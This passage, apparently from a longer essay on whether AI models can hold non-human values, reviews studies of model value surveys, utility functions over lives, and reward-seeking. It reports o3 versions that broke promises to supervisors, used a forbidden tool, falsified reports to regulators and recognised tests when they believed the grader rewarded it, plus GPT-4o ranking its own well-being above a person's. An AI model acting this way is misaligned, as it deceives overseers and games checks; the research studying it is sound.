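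Claude also had little reason to express any other values it might have. Almost any assistant would be professional when helping someone with a CV, so professionalism there reveals little about the assistant's values. Behavior is more informative when an agent has something to lose by it, which makes the conversations in which Claude resisted a user more useful as evidence. In those conversations it often appealed to preventing harm, but it had little to lose by doing so, because its training had rewarded such refusals.

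### Whether models lie outside the human range

One way to find out whether a model's values are human is to score people and models on the same values. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, using ten basic values identified by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, tradition, power and stimulation (a taste for novelty and excitement). They scored about 95,000 people from their answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about their beliefs and priorities. Then they put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and scored the replies in the same way.

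The people fell into five groups. The table shows how far the average human is from the centres of the largest and the most extreme groups, and from some of the models.

| Group or model | Distance from the human average |
|---|---|
| "Curious Idealists" (37.1% of people) | 0.171 |
| "Dynamic Challengers" (10.5% of people) | 0.691 |
| Hunyuan 7B | 0.410 |
| Doubao 1.5 | 0.536 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 |
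| GPT-5 | 0.974 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.079 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that advanced models form a compact cluster outside the spread of human values. They support this by measuring the distance between whole countries, accounting for variation among people within each one. The largest distance between any two countries is 0.484, and most models are further than that from even their nearest country.

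To find out whether a human being could hold a model's values, we need to compare the model with individual people, not countries. Countries contain many kinds of people, so they differ from one another much less than individuals do. Zhang and colleagues put the average distance between two people at 0.527, which is larger than the widest gap between countries, although the two measures are not quite the same. One person who answered the questionnaire 150,000 times would also produce a tight cluster, probably some way from every country, even though that person's values are human.

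The boundary of the human range is doubtful too. Zhang and colleagues describe the Dynamic Challengers as outside the natural range of human values, but about 10,000 of the people in the survey belong to that group. Six of the 22 models they list individually are no further from the human average than the group's centre is. Those models may differ from the average in a different direction, so this doesn't prove that they are inside the human range, but it makes it hard to say that models in general are outside it.

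Gemini 2.5 Pro is a better candidate, at more than twice the Challengers' distance. Its three strongest values were universalism (concern for all people and for nature), hedonism and benevolence. Someone who cared about everyone, liked to enjoy herself and was kind to her friends would be easy to understand, even if her answers were more extreme than anyone's in the survey. Because the map's dimensions are ten human values, it can show that a model weighs those values unusually, but not whether the model holds a value outside them.

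Earlier studies had the same limitation. *ValueBench* (2024) compares models on 453 values taken from 44 questionnaires that psychologists had designed for people. In the same year, Pablo Biedma and colleagues tried to avoid the limitation by asking more than 30 models to supply words for their own values. They grouped the answers statistically and found three main categories, Competence, Character and Integrity, which they described as a structured but non-human value system. None of these categories is about pleasure, comfort or staying alive, so the system lacks something that human value systems have. But many people also hope to be competent and honest, including some monks who have tried to care about little else.

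Cruz's view implies that agents without bodies will share human values only loosely, and most of the distances Zhang and colleagues measured fit that. But it doesn't explain the differences between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro is more than three times as far from the human average as Hunyuan 7B, though both lack a living body to the same degree. Training better explains these differences. Zhang and colleagues compared models before and after developers trained them to follow instructions, and found that this training always moved the centre of a model's values, but not always in the same direction. Alibaba's Qwen models moved almost straight toward the human average, while an early version of Meta's Llama moved in a substantially different direction.

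### How a model weighs lives

A questionnaire can show that a model favours kindness without showing what it would give up for it. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues made models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving someone's life. They then looked for a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number that can be used to predict the model's choices. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no such numbers can describe its preferences consistently. More capable models had fewer of these cycles, so their choices looked less like random answers and more like preferences.

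Some of the preferences were morally objectionable. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) chose as though one Japanese life were worth about ten American ones, and it ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. OpenAI presumably intended neither preference, which counts against Jaeger's view that an algorithm's goals always come from someone else.

The figure of ten needs some care, because it depends on how the model responds to numbers. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of saving N lives from a given country has the form

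U(N) = a ln N + b

where a measures how much the number of lives matters and b how much the model favours that country. If a is the same for both countries, the model will be indifferent between N₁ lives in the first and N₂ in the second when

N₁ / N₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁) / a)

Suppose b is 0.23 higher for the second country. If a is 1, one life there is worth 1.26 lives in the first country. If a is 0.1, one life there is worth about 10 lives in the first. The preference between the countries is equally strong in both cases, but the number of deaths affects the second model's preferences much less. An extreme exchange rate can therefore mean that a model strongly favors one nationality, or that it is nearly indifferent between one death and ten.

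Both failings are familiar in people. Governments and newspapers regularly treat some nationalities' deaths as more important than others. In a survey from the early 1990s, people offered about as much money to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds as to save 200,000. An American who valued Japanese lives ten times as highly as American ones would be unusual, but we would easily understand what was wrong with him.

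The choices were also hypothetical and forced. A model that values all lives equally still has to pick one of the two options, and a slight but consistent tendency toward one of them will look like a ranking. Choices between sentences cannot show whether GPT-4o would treat a Japanese user better than an American one.

### Learning to please the grader

Developers now train models on many tasks that a program can mark, for example by running a test on the model's code. In this form of reinforcement learning, the program, or *grader*, supplies the reward. A model might learn to write good code, or it might learn to do whatever the grader rewards. A model that learned either one would behave the same way as long as the grader rewards good code.

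Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish a model that seeks to please its grader from one that seeks to please OpenAI's leaders. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, news stories and academic papers in which the grader rewarded one style of code, such as single quotation marks, while the leaders preferred another, such as double quotation marks. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. A model that seeks to please the leaders should use double quotation marks in the first copy and single ones in the second, while a model that seeks to please the grader should do the opposite.

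Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on models they had trained to please one party. It usually identified the right party, though it had trouble with the model trained to please users. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader more. Behavior changed much less when the documents set users against OpenAI's leaders, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

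They also tried it with honesty. In this test, the model must promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, which it needs to finish its task. The table shows how often each version broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

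When the late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its word 91% of the time, but it seems to have done so mainly because it thought honesty would score well. Anyone who had seen only those cases would have concluded that it valued keeping its word. In a second test, where a model could falsify reports to regulators, the late version's behavior again depended far more than the early version's on what it believed about the grader.

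These results also cast doubt on the questionnaires. A model that gives the answers it predicts an examiner will like will score as kind and open-minded, whatever guides its behaviour elsewhere. People also flatter themselves in surveys, but they have not usually been trained for months to please a grader. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognised even the kind of test used in that study and answered accordingly. GPT-5.5, for instance, treated an open conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

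OpenAI never released these versions of o3, and the trend was weak in some of the coding tests. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and found no such change. But newer commercial models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one.

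### A new value or an old one

Wanting to please a grader is not obviously foreign to humans. People try to please examiners, though most of them want something further, such as a degree or a job. A model might likewise seek a grader's approval only because a low score would lead to further training, which could change something else it cares about. Højmark and colleagues call this *instrumental* reward-seeking. Their measure cannot distinguish it from *terminal* reward-seeking, in which approval is the model's final goal. If the o3 versions sought approval as a means, the experiment doesn't show what they valued.

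Even if the models sought reward for its own sake, this wouldn't quite be the wish to be liked, because the grader is a program that runs tests and has no opinion of anyone. But people also become attached to scores. Some shake a pedometer to reach 10,000 steps, even though they know it does nothing for their health. They would probably laugh if caught, which suggests that they don't endorse what they are doing. In one example selected by Højmark and colleagues, a version of o3 named graders as a higher priority than the user's instructions, but a single transcript can't show that the model would stand by that ranking.

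The system's tendency may be best described as a familiar kind of motive, wanting approval, with a new object. A defender of confinement can fairly object that "wanting approval" is so general that it would cover almost anything a trained system learned to do. The same objection applies to describing every moral reform as an extension of sympathy. The experiment does establish that a system without bodily needs can acquire a strong tendency that its developers did not want and that overrides a promise. If such tendencies can become values, then values can arise without bodily needs such as hunger.

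### Trying to move models away from human beings

Early in 2026, a researcher tested whether written principles could move models away from human-centred answers. The principles drew on Bostrom's idea of a *cosmic host*, one or more civilisations so powerful that their preferences prevail across the universe. Bostrom suggests that humans and the AI systems they build may have reason to respect its norms. One version assumed a 10% chance that the host and its norms exist, and the other assumed 90%. The researcher then gave models 30 moral dilemmas, each with one answer that was best for human welfare, another for reducing suffering, and another for the host.

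The models were all from late 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 strongly favoured human beings, and GPT-5.1 generally chose to reduce suffering. Gemini 3 Pro was the easiest to sway, and chose the host's side more often when the principles made the host's existence likely. Overall, the models stayed closer to human concerns than the principles recommended.

The tests were exploratory. AI models wrote the dilemmas, using themes from science fiction, fantasy and indigenous stories, so the tested models may have matched the plots to existing stories and answered according to how those stories usually end. A model's resistance to the principles is also weak evidence that it couldn't adopt them. A sensible person who read several pages about an unseen civilisation would also refuse to sacrifice a village to it, and we wouldn't conclude that she couldn't change her values.

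Instructions change some of a model's values more than others. Zhang and colleagues gave models scenarios that put them under economic or social pressure. The weight the models gave to power, stimulation and hedonism changed easily, while the weight they gave to benevolence and universalism hardly changed. The researchers also compared ways of shifting each of the ten values in two small models, and changing the prompt was enough in 13 of the 20 cases. If a paragraph of text can change how a model ranks power, its preference was barely stable, and it is questionable whether that preference was a value at all.

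Further training can change a model much more. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a small version of Qwen3.5 choose its own reward. After each answer, the model gave itself a score from 0 to 9, without any criteria, and training made highly scored answers more likely. Zhong ran this 60 times, starting from the same model and using the same 2,400 questions in the same order. Each run used one of two ways of asking for the score. One trained model professed love for the universe, another professed loyalty to the Party, and another claimed to be the guardian angel of China. Some produced strings of hyphenated nonsense, and one learned to praise its own answer as complete and worth full marks.

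Zhong calls this mostly a toy project, and a persona is not necessarily a set of values. Still, small accidents early in training led to very different characters, even with the same starting point and nearly the same surroundings. Apart from the nonsense, the personas are ones that human writers have already described, so a model that nobody is steering may take on such personas.

### Training in place of a body

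Natural selection favours animals whose tastes suit their bodies and surroundings. Training may similarly strengthen whatever habits earn a model reward. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

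An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, helps to explain why. It resembles the *replicator equation*, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads. Let p be the share of attempts in which a model thinks about what the grader wants, s₁ its average reward when it does, and s₀ its average reward when it doesn't. Then, in the simplest case,

rate of change of p = p(1 − p)(s₁ − s₀)

If thinking about the grader improves the reward by 0.1 and the model does it in 1% of attempts, the habit spreads at a rate of about 0.001. When the model does it in half of its attempts, the rate is 0.025, or 25 times as fast. The habit stops spreading if the model learns to do equally well without it, because the difference in reward, s₁ − s₀, is then zero. Asking what the grader wants can help with every kind of task, so each new kind gives the model more practice at it, whereas a trick for one kind of task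 helps only with that kind. The toy model makes the unrealistic assumption that the two skills are completely separate.

Selection also acts on whole models, since companies keep some versions and discard others. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) treats the copies of a model as a lineage and borrows an evolutionary theory from Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo. Suppose people reward honesty in 80% of generations and finishing the task at any cost in the other 20%, and that copies which make the wrong choice leave no successors. If a share f of the copies is honest, the long-run growth of the lineage depends on

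0.8 ln f + 0.2 ln(1 − f)

This is greatest when f = 0.8. A lineage in which every copy is honest dies out the first time people reward something else. In this simple model, selection reproduces people's inconsistency instead of settling on the value they reward most often. Real companies can protect a model they think is good from one bad generation, so the result is more a warning about careless selection than a forecast.

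These accounts give training the role that Origin gives to body and surroundings. But an animal's body has needs throughout its life, while a model's reward usually stops when training ends and the habits remain. Training is therefore a cause of a model's values, but it doesn't have to continue for them to last. Nobody chose what hunger would be like, whereas developers can choose a different reward.

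A defender of confinement might answer that a model's training is its body and environment. This makes Origin true of language models, but only on the broad reading of "environment", which includes everything an agent has read. A model's training text includes the arguments of abolitionists, monks and antinatalists, so on that reading its frame may include a large part of the human range, even without a human body. Models with the same architecture but different training would have different frames, so the frame would belong to a training run and not to a kind of agent.

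These measurements don't settle whether a model could abandon the values it learned in training by reasoning about them. The closest thing to a test is Zhang and colleagues' comparison of models that answered immediately with models that reasoned first. Reasoning raised the average score for hedonism by 0.056 and for achievement by 0.047, and changed the other eight values by less. These shifts are small compared with the differences between models. But the models were reasoning about how to answer a questionnaire, and nobody had given them an argument against their values or asked whether they wanted to keep them.
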